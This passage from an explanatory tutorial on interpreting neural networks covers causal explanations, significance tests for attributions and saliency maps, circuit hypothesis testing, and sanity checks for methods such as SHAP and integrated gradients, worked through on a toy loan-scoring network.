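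But the test for spurious causes is stricter than AC2. AC2 allows holding the derived inputs at their actual values, which gives the network the same input as ignoring the dependencies. All 167 spurious causes therefore satisfy AC2 and can fail only the minimality condition. The 14.9% figure covers changes that would not have altered the prediction once the derived inputs changed accordingly, and the definition alone does not exclude such changes.

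One of Strobel and colleagues' examples has a cause of this kind. A bank's network rates an applicant as high-risk, and negative cashflow is one of two causes. If the cashflow improves and everything else follows its equation, the applicant acquires "unsecured exposure" and remains high-risk. The rating changes only if unsecured exposure is also held at its actual value, "no". The algorithm outputs this condition as the cause's contingency. A reader looking for a change that would have worked should prefer causes with an empty contingency, which in this example means the other cause, high expenses.

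The method makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that every variable in the causal model is yes-or-no, so features such as income need cutoffs. With continuous values, the search would no longer be finite. The second is that the causal model is known and correct. For SNAP, Strobel and colleagues could take the model from federal regulations, though they left out deductions and state waivers. Lenders have no regulation describing how debt leads to missed payments. Even with a correct model, a cause may include a derived input such as "eligible", which a caseworker can't change directly.

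### Searching for causes of each hidden unit

*A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda, 2025) presents CENNET, which doesn't need a causal model in advance. It looks for links between the inputs and each unit in the last hidden layer. In early experiments, searching for direct causes of the final outcome missed some inputs known to matter, and searching unit by unit gave a fuller list.

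CENNET first sorts numerical values into three categories. For each unit, it then uses a modified PC algorithm to find the inputs that remain statistically linked to the unit no matter which other inputs it controls for. Once these inputs are known, the unit's other possible causes provide no further information about its activation.

CENNET then scores possible reasons for one prediction. A reason r is the value of one input or a combination of values. Its *explanation power* for a unit with activation n is:

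EEP(n, r) = log [P(n | r) / P(n)]

This is positive if the activation is more common among cases with r than among cases in general. The total score combines the units, where w is a unit's weight into the output and b is the output's bias:

TEP(r) = sum of w × n × EEP(n, r) over all units with a positive EEP, plus 2b

The bias appears twice because Isozaki and colleagues add it once for units with positive weights and once for those with negative weights. The bias is the same for every reason, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

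For the applicant (1, 1, 1), with all eight applicants equally common and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Reason | From h1 | From h2 | From h3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| High debt | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Steady income | 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 2.77 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The top reason is the pair of bad marks, which is also the actual cause when only the inputs are variables. Scoring combinations directly is an advantage over methods that only score features individually.

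The score works less well for the applicant (1, 0, 1), who has missed payments but no high debt. Removing the missed payments would have led to approval, so they are an actual cause by themselves. But h1 is 1 for this applicant, for half of all applicants and for half of those with missed payments, so missed payments score log 1 = 0. The combination "missed payments and no high debt" scores 0.69, although not having high debt is no reason to refuse a loan. CENNET measures how well a reason predicts each unit's particular activation, not whether it changed the decision.

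Isozaki and colleagues compared CENNET with four other methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. They generated some of the data from formulas and some from expert-built causal models of subjects such as severe weather and car insurance. They then trained small networks on the data and checked how highly each method ranked the direct causes of the outcome.

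CENNET did about as well as SHAP and LIME when several inputs contributed separately, and better when the effect depended on combinations of inputs. However, the other methods had to score a combination by adding up the importance of its inputs. On the expert models, CENNET was best in seven of ten settings. For one weather variable, it gave the direct cause an average rank of 1.4, while SHAP gave it 7.7. In one medical setting, though, CENNET's average rank was 28.3, compared with about 7 for LIME.

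These rankings test whether a method finds the direct causes of the outcome in the data, rather than the inputs the network used. A network may rely on an indirect cause or something that merely occurs alongside the outcome. An explanation that correctly identified that input would then get a worse rank.

Isozaki and colleagues prefer the term "characteristic correlation" to "causality". A link means that an input carries information about a unit that no set of the other inputs can replace. It doesn't show that changing the input would change the prediction, because CENNET doesn't intervene on the network. An input can also affect a unit even when the search finds no link between them. If the applicants who missed payments were exactly those with high debt, each feature would make the other redundant, and the search could drop missed payments even though h1 gives both features the same weight.

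## Estimating statistical significance

Some of the methods above rely on significance tests, such as the z-test that Ahmad and colleagues apply to the effects of cutting connections. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no effect. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, often 0.05, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant.

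A p-value only makes sense if the result could have turned out differently. A forward pass involves no chance, so the effect of setting h1 to 0 for the loan applicant (1, 1, 1) has no p-value until someone specifies what varies.

### Five sources of randomness

At least five things can vary, and each leads to a different null hypothesis:

| What varies | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
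|---|---|---|
| The values that replace a feature or activation | Replacing it doesn't change this output on average | This output depends on it, compared with the chosen reference group |
| Samples drawn inside the explanation method | The full calculation would give a contribution of zero | The contribution isn't an accident of sampling |
| Noise in the input | The highlighted part has the same underlying signal as a reference | The input really is different there |
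| Training | Networks trained in the same way would give the feature no contribution on average | The contribution isn't a quirk of one training run |
| The population of inputs | The feature has no typical effect across the population | The feature matters for the population, though perhaps not for this input |

Tests of these hypotheses can give different results for the same feature. Missed payments would be highly significant in a population test with enough applicants, although removing them would not have helped the applicant (1, 1, 1).

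More computation can reduce the sampling noise in methods such as SHAP and LIME to almost nothing. Variation across training runs remains, but it may not matter to the applicant, because the bank used one network, and the contributions in that network don't depend on what another training run would have produced.

### Effect size and significance

Suppose a researcher replaces both the applicant's missed payments and high debt with the values of one randomly drawn reference applicant, and 30% of the reference applicants have neither problem. The score drops by 1, from 0.6 to −0.4, in 30% of draws and stays at 0.6 in the rest. The mean drop is 0.3, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46.

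If exactly 30% of the draws have neither problem, the z-test gives:

| Number of draws | Mean drop | 95% confidence interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.291 to 0.309 | 65 |

The effect is the same in both rows, and the larger z only means that the researcher has measured it more precisely. The test is hardly needed here. Replacing the bad marks never raises this applicant's score, so a single draw with a drop disproves the null hypothesis that the mean drop is zero.

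A tiny effect can also be statistically significant. If only 1% of the reference applicants had neither problem, the mean drop would be 0.01, and the bank would still refuse after 99% of the replacements. Yet with 10,000 draws, z would be about 10. The mean drop and its confidence interval are therefore more informative than the p-value, as long as the researcher also describes the reference group.

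### Testing many units at once

A test at the 0.05 level rejects a true null hypothesis up to 5% of the time. If a researcher tests 1,000 units for correlation with the output over a sample of inputs, and none is truly correlated, about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 will still look significant. The signs of emotion in the dead salmon's brain were false findings of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them.

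The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 units, each p-value has to be below 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but it can miss many real effects.

A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies:

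p-value ≤ rank × 0.05 / number of tests

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure lists findings from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one whose p-value is at or below 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then accepts that finding and all those above it in the list. With 1,000 tests, the 40th smallest p-value only has to be at or below 0.002. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the accepted findings will be false on average.

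Either correction has to cover every unit the researcher tried, including those left out of the paper. Interventions can avoid part of the problem. If a unit has no path to the output, its activation may still correlate with the output by chance, but changing the unit does not change the output for any input.

### Shuffling the steps of a gradual change

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, test whether a visible property, such as the colour of an animal's fur, affects a network's output on one image. An image-editing model changes the property gradually, and the network classifies every version. The effect size is the average of the absolute rate of change:

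effect = average of |change in output per step|

The absolute value is there because an effect can reverse. If a young person's hair turns from brown to grey to white, an age classifier may first predict a higher age and then a lower one, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last images could miss these changes.

Noise can also produce a large average change, so Penzel and Denzler use a *shuffle test*. They randomly reassign the outputs to the steps 10,000 times, recalculate the effect each time, and compare the original effect with the shuffled ones at a significance level of 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the outputs have no systematic relationship with the property.

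A simplified version of the test works on the loan network. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), lowering x3 from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25 gives scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so the average difference between consecutive scores is 0.1. Across all 120 possible orders of these five scores, the average difference is 0.2. Only the fully rising and fully falling orders have an average as small as 0.1, which gives a p-value of 2/120 ≈ 0.017. With six evenly spaced values of x3, the p-value would be 2/720 ≈ 0.003.

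The trend is significant because it is so smooth, regardless of its size. If steady income lowered the score by 0.0004 instead of 0.4, the p-value would be the same. In either case, the bank would refuse the applicant at every step.

Penzel and Denzler's results show the same gap between significance and size. They trained three networks to tell cats from dogs, two of them on photos in which fur colour was strongly linked to the animal. For one photo of a dog, they gradually darkened the fur or the background:

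| Training photos | Effect of fur colour | Effect of background |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0110 | 0.00013 |

All six effects were significant. An effect of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. The background's effect was 0.00006, so changing the output that much would take more than 160 steps. The fur effects were nearly equal in all three networks, but darkening the fur changed the predicted animal only in the two biased ones. One has to look at the prediction itself, as well as the effect and its p-value, to tell whether a property decided this prediction.

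The result also depends on the editing model. If it changes the animal's face while darkening the fur, the test can't separate the two effects. Penzel and Denzler point out that users can inspect the edited images for such problems.

### Testing a region that the network highlighted

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that were most important for a network's output. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) test whether the marked region differs from the same region in a reference image, such as a brain scan of a healthy person. To account for noise in the input, they treat each pixel as an unknown signal plus normally distributed noise, whose variance they assume is known. In one version of the test, the null hypothesis is that the average signal in the region is the same in both images.

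The network selects the region from the noisy image, so it may select those pixels because noise made them bright. An ordinary test would compare the average pixel values in the two regions as if the region had been chosen beforehand. Running that test on the same image counts the noise as evidence twice, which statisticians call *double dipping*.

A single pixel is enough to show how large the error can be. Suppose its signal is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the network highlights the pixel only if its value is at least 2. The observed value is 2.3. Without any selection, the probability of a value this high is 0.011, which looks significant. But the network highlights the pixel in only 2.3% of images, and in nearly half of these the value is at least 2.3:

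0.0107 / 0.0228 ≈ 0.47

A *selective p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, among the cases in which the network would have selected the same region. It can still be small when the signal is strong, and would be about 0.001 for an observed value of 4.

Those cases are difficult to find with a real network. Miwa and colleagues vary only the difference they are testing and hold the rest of the data fixed, so the possible images lie along a line. They then find the parts of this line on which the network would mark the same region, and calculate the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those parts.

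In an example with two brain scans, the ordinary and selective p-values were both 0.00 to two decimal places for the scan with a tumour. For the scan without one, the ordinary p-value was again 0.00, a false positive, while the selective p-value was 0.43.

A Bonferroni correction would be of little use here because an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, which is more than a million for just 20 pixels. As Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) note in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, splitting the data into one part for choosing the region and another for testing it doesn't work for a single image either.

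Searching the line can take a lot of computing. Adding conditions makes the search easier and still controls false findings, but the test becomes less likely to detect a real difference. Shiraishi and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower bounds for the p-value during the search. They can stop early once the upper bound falls below the significance level or the lower bound reaches it.

*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi et al., 2025) extends the approach to networks that process graphs. In the main example, the graph represents a recording of brain activity, and each node is a short segment from one sensor. The test compares the nodes the network marked as important with those it marked as unimportant, so it doesn't need a reference recording. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same average signal.

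These null hypotheses all concern the input, not what the network did with it. A network with random weights could happen to highlight a tumour, and the test would correctly find a difference from the healthy scan. Conversely, the p-value of 0.43 for the scan without a tumour doesn't mean that the network ignored the highlighted region. The network may have reacted strongly to noise there, which an engineer investigating a wrong diagnosis would want to know. Testing whether the network used a region requires changing the region and running the network again.

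### Testing a feature across a population

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, test whether a feature makes a trained model more accurate across a population. They use cases with known outcomes that played no part in the training. For each case, they replace, or *mask*, the feature with a reference value, such as the training average for a number or the opposite value for a yes-or-no feature. The feature's effect on that case is:

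effect = error with the feature masked − error with its actual value

A positive effect means the feature made this prediction more accurate. The null hypothesis is that the median effect is zero or negative. If the median is exactly zero, each effect is as likely to be positive as negative, so the number of positive effects has the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. This holds for any sample size if the effects are independent and have a continuous distribution with a single median.

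Suppose 8 of 10 effects are positive. The probability of at least 8 heads in 10 tosses is 0.055, and the probability of at least 9 is 0.011. An ordinary test at the 0.05 level would not reject the null hypothesis here, and it would reject a true one at most 1.1% of the time. AICO makes the level exact by drawing the p-value at random between 0.011 and 0.055, so it rejects with a probability of about 89%. Giesecke and colleagues note that researchers can report the interval instead of drawing a p-value from it.

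The simulated data used to test AICO had 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome. In each of ten experiments, all with newly trained neural networks, AICO found all 12 relevant features and none of the seven irrelevant ones. Each experiment had 500,000 test cases, enough for a feature that improves only about 50.12% of the predictions to be significant at the 0.05 level. AICO therefore also estimates the median effect, with a confidence interval.

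A median can hide a feature that matters greatly to a minority. Suppose 60% of the bank's applicants have high debt. For these applicants, masking the missed payments leaves the score unchanged, so the median effect is zero and missed payments can't be significant. Yet for the other 40%, missed payments decide whether the bank refuses the loan. (The loan network also breaks the assumption that the effects are continuous, but a version with slightly noisy scores could have much the same problem.)

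AICO also has a stand-alone version, which masks all the features and then restores one. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), restoring the missed-payments feature changes the score from 0 to 1, so this version can detect overlapping features. But in the simulations, it was more likely to miss features that acted mainly through interactions, and it selected more irrelevant ones.

AICO tests whether a feature improves the network's accuracy, so a feature can strongly influence the network's outputs and still fail the test. For example, a feature that makes most predictions worse has a negative median effect and isn't significant under AICO. The test therefore doesn't show which features drove a particular prediction, especially a wrong one.

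Horel and Giesecke, two of AICO's inventors, had earlier developed a gradient-based test in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019). It averages the squared gradient for a feature over the population, so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel out. The null hypothesis is that this average is zero. The test is a large-sample approximation and covers only networks with one hidden layer. It tests the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which the network is supposed to approximate, whereas AICO tests the trained model itself.

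### Uncertainty from training

In *CXPlain* (2019), Schwab and Karlen train a second model to explain the first model's predictions. They mask each feature in turn and record how much the first model's error increases. Each feature's importance is its share of the total increase, and the second model learns to predict these shares without being given the correct outcome.

Schwab and Karlen estimate uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new training set at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and train an explanation model on it. They repeat this several times, then use the median importance across the models as the estimate and the spread as an interval. A wide interval means the estimate may be wrong.

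They tested these warnings on a network that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 3s. For the most important pixels, wider intervals tended to go with larger errors in the importance ranking. An ensemble of five explanation models was enough for a significant correlation, and an ensemble of 100 did better.

The bootstrap doesn't retrain the network that made the prediction, so the intervals only cover uncertainty in the explanation models. The intervals can also be narrow when the explanation is unhelpful. Suppose the correct score for the applicant (1, 1, 1) was 0. Masking steady income raises the squared error from 0.36 to 1, while masking either bad mark alone leaves it at 0.36. Steady income therefore gets all the importance, and the bad marks get none. Even if a hundred explanation models all produced exactly this result, it wouldn't explain why the bank refused the loan.

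*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how SHAP contributions might change with slightly different training data. The method works only for decision trees and combinations of trees, such as random forests. A tree sorts cases into groups called leaves, and each leaf's prediction is the share of its training cases in a given class. Zhu and colleagues keep the tree's sorting rules fixed and add a few imaginary cases of unknown class. If a leaf has 20 positive cases out of 60, one extra case could move its prediction from 0.333 to anywhere between 20/61 ≈ 0.328 and 21/61 ≈ 0.344. They then calculate the resulting range of SHAP contributions.

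For a patient whom a decision tree classified as not diabetic, blood glucose contributed most (0.137), followed by body mass index (0.130). When two imaginary cases were placed wherever they would change the contributions most, the ranges were 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, but both clearly contributed more than age, whose range was 0.053 to 0.073.

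The researchers compared the widths of these intervals with how much SHAP contributions varied across 100 retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. So, at least in forests, the contributions of features with wider intervals also tend to vary more after retraining. The correlation doesn't show that the intervals contain the retrained contributions, so they are not confidence intervals. A neural network has no leaves to add imaginary cases to, so measuring this variation directly would mean retraining it several times.

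### Comparing circuits with random ones

A circuit found in a language model may perform no better than a random part of the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested for this in four circuits that earlier researchers had discovered in small models. One predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The third continues repeated sequences, and the fourth fills in variable names in code documentation.

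Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits from paths through the model and compared each with the discovered circuit on how closely it reproduced the full model's performance. The null hypothesis was that the discovered circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 0.05 level, the discovered circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

The circuits for names and years did significantly better than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The other two beat random circuits with 30% as many connections. This is good evidence that the discovered circuits didn't perform well by luck, but a circuit can pass this test and still contain many unnecessary connections. Removing about half the connections from the circuit for years, or about 20% from the circuit for names, hardly affected performance.

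Three stricter tests compared the circuits with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on roughly half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections. They used a Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

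None of the four circuits passed the equivalence test. The circuit for repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and the one for variable names passed only the minimality test. Two other circuits, which researchers had built into models, passed all three.

The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data show a significant departure from it. A poor circuit can therefore pass if it is tested on too few examples. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure.

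Removing a circuit can also give misleading results. For names and years, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, but not when they were zeros. The researchers concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Another possible comparison is with networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same explanation method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculating:

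p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, which is low enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. Even 20 random networks would be enough for that. But testing 1,000 units at the same level with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 19,999 random networks.

The researchers applied this test to *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a network's activations. Their probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did clearly better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. The random copies had learned nothing about language, but their activations still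 carried enough information about the words in a review for a probe to use.

For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than probes of the random copies. A probe's success at the other layers is therefore not good evidence of anything the network learned to compute. Those layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the embeddings that enter the network.

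Shuffling the review labels tests whether the activations carry any information about sentiment. Giving random weights to only one part of the network helps test whether that part matters. A random network is a weaker comparison for a single intervention, because replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features already shows that those features affect the trained model's answer.

Even exact interventions can lead to unstable circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the causal effect of the same component varied greatly from one input to the next. In the loan network, for example, setting h2 to 0 raises the score by 1 for the applicant (1, 1, 1) but does not change it for (1, 0, 1). Both effects are exact, but their average depends on how many applicants of each kind are in the sample.

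Circuit discovery methods usually average such effects over a dataset, and many use fast approximations that add further errors. Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting how stable a circuit is.

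## Checking how far an explanation can be trusted

A statistically significant contribution can still belong to a bad explanation, and there is usually no correct explanation to check it against. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when an explanation looks odd, a viewer can't tell whether the method or the network is at fault. A heat map that highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photos would have looked like a mistake, even though the classifier did rely on the tag.

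Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on automatic checks and sorted the checks into 41 groups. Several of the most useful checks only involve changing one thing and running the method again.

### Run it again with another seed

SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so a second run on the same input can give different contributions. Suppose someone estimates the Shapley values for the loan applicant (1, 1, 1) from ten randomly drawn orders. In each order, the bad mark that comes first gets all the credit, so the two marks get equal values only if each comes first in five orders, which happens in about 25% of runs. In the other 75%, one mark looks more important, and the next run may reverse the ranking. With 10,000 orders, the typical error falls to 0.005.

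In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this noise on a random forest that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people several times with each method. Between runs, age's share of all the contributions typically changed by 0.09 percentage points with SHAP and 0.44 with LIME. Patel calls this movement the *noise floor*. A smaller change could come from rerunning the method.

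The noise floor was useful for testing the effect of feature encoding. Data engineers often group ages into bins for reasons unrelated to explanations. Patel left the forest unchanged but replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 counted as 29.

| Bins of equal width | Change in SHAP's age contribution, as a multiple of its noise floor | Same for LIME | Predictions that changed class |
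|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |

Bins with equal numbers of people gave a similar pattern. Depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% of the people had a large change in SHAP's age contribution even though their predicted class stayed the same. A company that only checked whether binning reduced accuracy would have missed these changes. The order of the features hardly changed, though, and the top three were typically the same.

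Not all of this movement is error, because binning the ages also changes what SHAP is explaining. Patel proves that for this version of SHAP, binning the ages is the same as explaining the original forest for a person of the rounded age, compared with other people of rounded ages. LIME's smaller response isn't clearly an advantage, since its higher noise may be hiding an effect. The study covers one feature, one dataset and no neural networks, so its numbers won't carry over to other cases, but anyone can measure a noise floor with a few more runs.

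Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT don't use a random seed. Building an attribution graph doesn't either once the transcoder is trained, but training the transcoder does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds find different features. Their company, Guide Labs, builds language models designed to be explainable, so it has an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of methods for explaining ordinary ones. For the Dallas prompt, one could train a second transcoder from a different seed and see whether "Texas" features appear again.

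### Change the input slightly

If two inputs are nearly identical and get nearly the same output, one would expect similar explanations. Suppose the bank recorded its two bad marks as fractions instead of yes or no, and compare two applicants:

| Applicant | Score | Missed payments, gradient times input | Missed payments, integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.49, 1) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
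| (0.51, 0.51, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradient times input fails the check because its attributions jump, but the jump reflects a real change in the network. The unit h2 switches on when the two marks add up to more than 1. Integrated gradients averages over this switch, which makes its attributions steadier but hides the jump.

A method can be too stable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that methods whose contributions change continuously with the input can fail to show a person which way to change a feature. This can happen near a decision boundary, where the best direction can flip suddenly. Stability is a reasonable requirement only where the network responds similarly to the inputs being compared.

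With a language model, a small change might be a rewording. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. If a reworded prompt gets the same answer through an apparently different chain, at least one of the chains probably contains details that depend on the wording. A researcher should leave those details out of any general claim.

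### Try another method

Patel cites work by Krishna and colleagues on the *disagreement problem*, in which different methods often disagree about the same prediction and practitioners choose between them by rules of thumb. Some disagreements disappear once someone spells out what each method measures. This was the case for the applicant's missed payments, which gradient times input scored at 0 and integrated gradients at 0.5. If methods still disagree after the researcher has matched the output, the baseline and the features, they may be dividing the credit for an interaction between features differently, or one of them may be a poor approximation.

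Equally good networks can also disagree about which features matter most. Suppose that in the bank's data, everyone with missed payments has high debt and vice versa. One network computes x1 − 0.4 x3 and another computes x2 − 0.4 x3. They give every applicant in the data the same score, but a correct ranking puts missed payments first for one network and high debt first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof, that when equally good models can rank correlated features differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Declaring the two features tied avoids the contradiction. The theorem is a problem for a researcher's claim that missed payments matter more than debt in credit scoring generally, but not for a bank's explanation of one refusal.

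### Randomise the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test an explanation by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and explaining the same input again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

Suppose the new output weights of the loan network happen to be −1, 1 and 0.4, the opposite of the old ones. The applicant's score becomes −0.6, and the bank approves the loan. The contributions from integrated gradients change from 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4 to −0.5, −0.5 and 0.4. But if the bank displays only the sizes of the contributions, as some heat maps do, the picture stays the same even though the two networks give opposite scores.

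Explanations from before and after randomisation can be similar even when the explanation method is sound. If only the output weights are randomised, the two bad marks will always get equal credit, because they still feed h1 and h2 with equal weights. Researchers therefore often randomise one layer after another and watch how the explanation changes. Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

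### Compare the scores with interventions

A more direct check is to change the parts that an explanation ranks highly and see whether the output responds as it should. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied this check to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of one layer into 32,768 features. They then trained a small classifier to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and explained its output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Finally, they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the gap between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

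With a neural classifier and 116 features, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP and integrated gradients each correlated at 0.28 with the size of the effects, and no method predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

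Part of the gap probably arises because SHAP explained the classifier, while the interventions acted on GPT-2's own output. In a second version with a linear classifier, the SHAP values were exact, but their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05. The classifier may use the features differently from GPT-2. The experiment is therefore a strong reason not to present an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model, but it is weaker evidence about how well SHAP explains whatever system one applies it to.

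Xie and Al-Moubayed also asked whether SHAP values for a single sentence predict effects better than SHAP values averaged over many sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they collected the features that ranked highest on either list, set each one to zero, and correlated the SHAP values with the sizes of the effects. With the neural classifier, they found:

| Features included | SHAP for this sentence | Averaged SHAP |
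|---|---|---|
| All those collected | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Only those active on the sentence | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The single-sentence values score far better in the first row because of inactive features. Many features with a high average are inactive on any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, as with h2 for the loan applicant (1, 0, 1). A method can predict this lack of effect just by checking whether the feature is active. Among active features, the averages did better. Single-sentence values were still better at predicting direction, at 0.09 against −0.44, but 0.09 is close to useless, and most of the difference comes from how badly the averages did.

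The methods were also much better at detecting what was present than what was missing. When the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word.

#### A high score on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses interventions to compare methods on a larger scale. Each method ranks the components of a language model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components as a circuit, replaces the activations of the others with their values on a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's original preference for one answer over another remains. It repeats this for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model to all of it, then computes the area under the resulting curve.

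*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents MAttr, a method that ranked first with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random number k, partly replaces the components outside the current top k, and adjusts the ranking so that this replacement changes the answer less. The method produces one ranking for a whole task, not for a single prompt.

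A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference more than fivefold on average. This can happen in the loan network. The applicant (1, 1, 1) scores 0.6 and the contrasting applicant (0, 0, 1) scores −0.4, a difference of 1. If only h1 keeps its value for (1, 1, 1), and h2 and h3 take their values for the contrasting applicant, the score is 2 − 0 − 0.4 = 1.6, and the difference from the contrasting applicant's score is 2. By this measure the circuit is 200% faithful, because it leaves out the unit that lowers the score.

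Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25. MAttr also trains on the same difference in logits that the benchmark measures. They therefore propose another measure, which counts how often a circuit still scores the original answer above the alternative and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr was either the best on this measure or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component. This result is less impressive, but it is better evidence that MAttr finds the right components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a similar problem with faithfulness scores, which can be higher for one circuit than for another of equal size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

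### When several explanations pass every check

Two competing explanations can both pass all these checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether explanations are *identifiable*, a term from statistics meaning that only one fits the evidence. The study used networks small enough to try every possibility.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the activations, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could be carrying them out. They found 159 matches that passed an intervention test perfectly,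 including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

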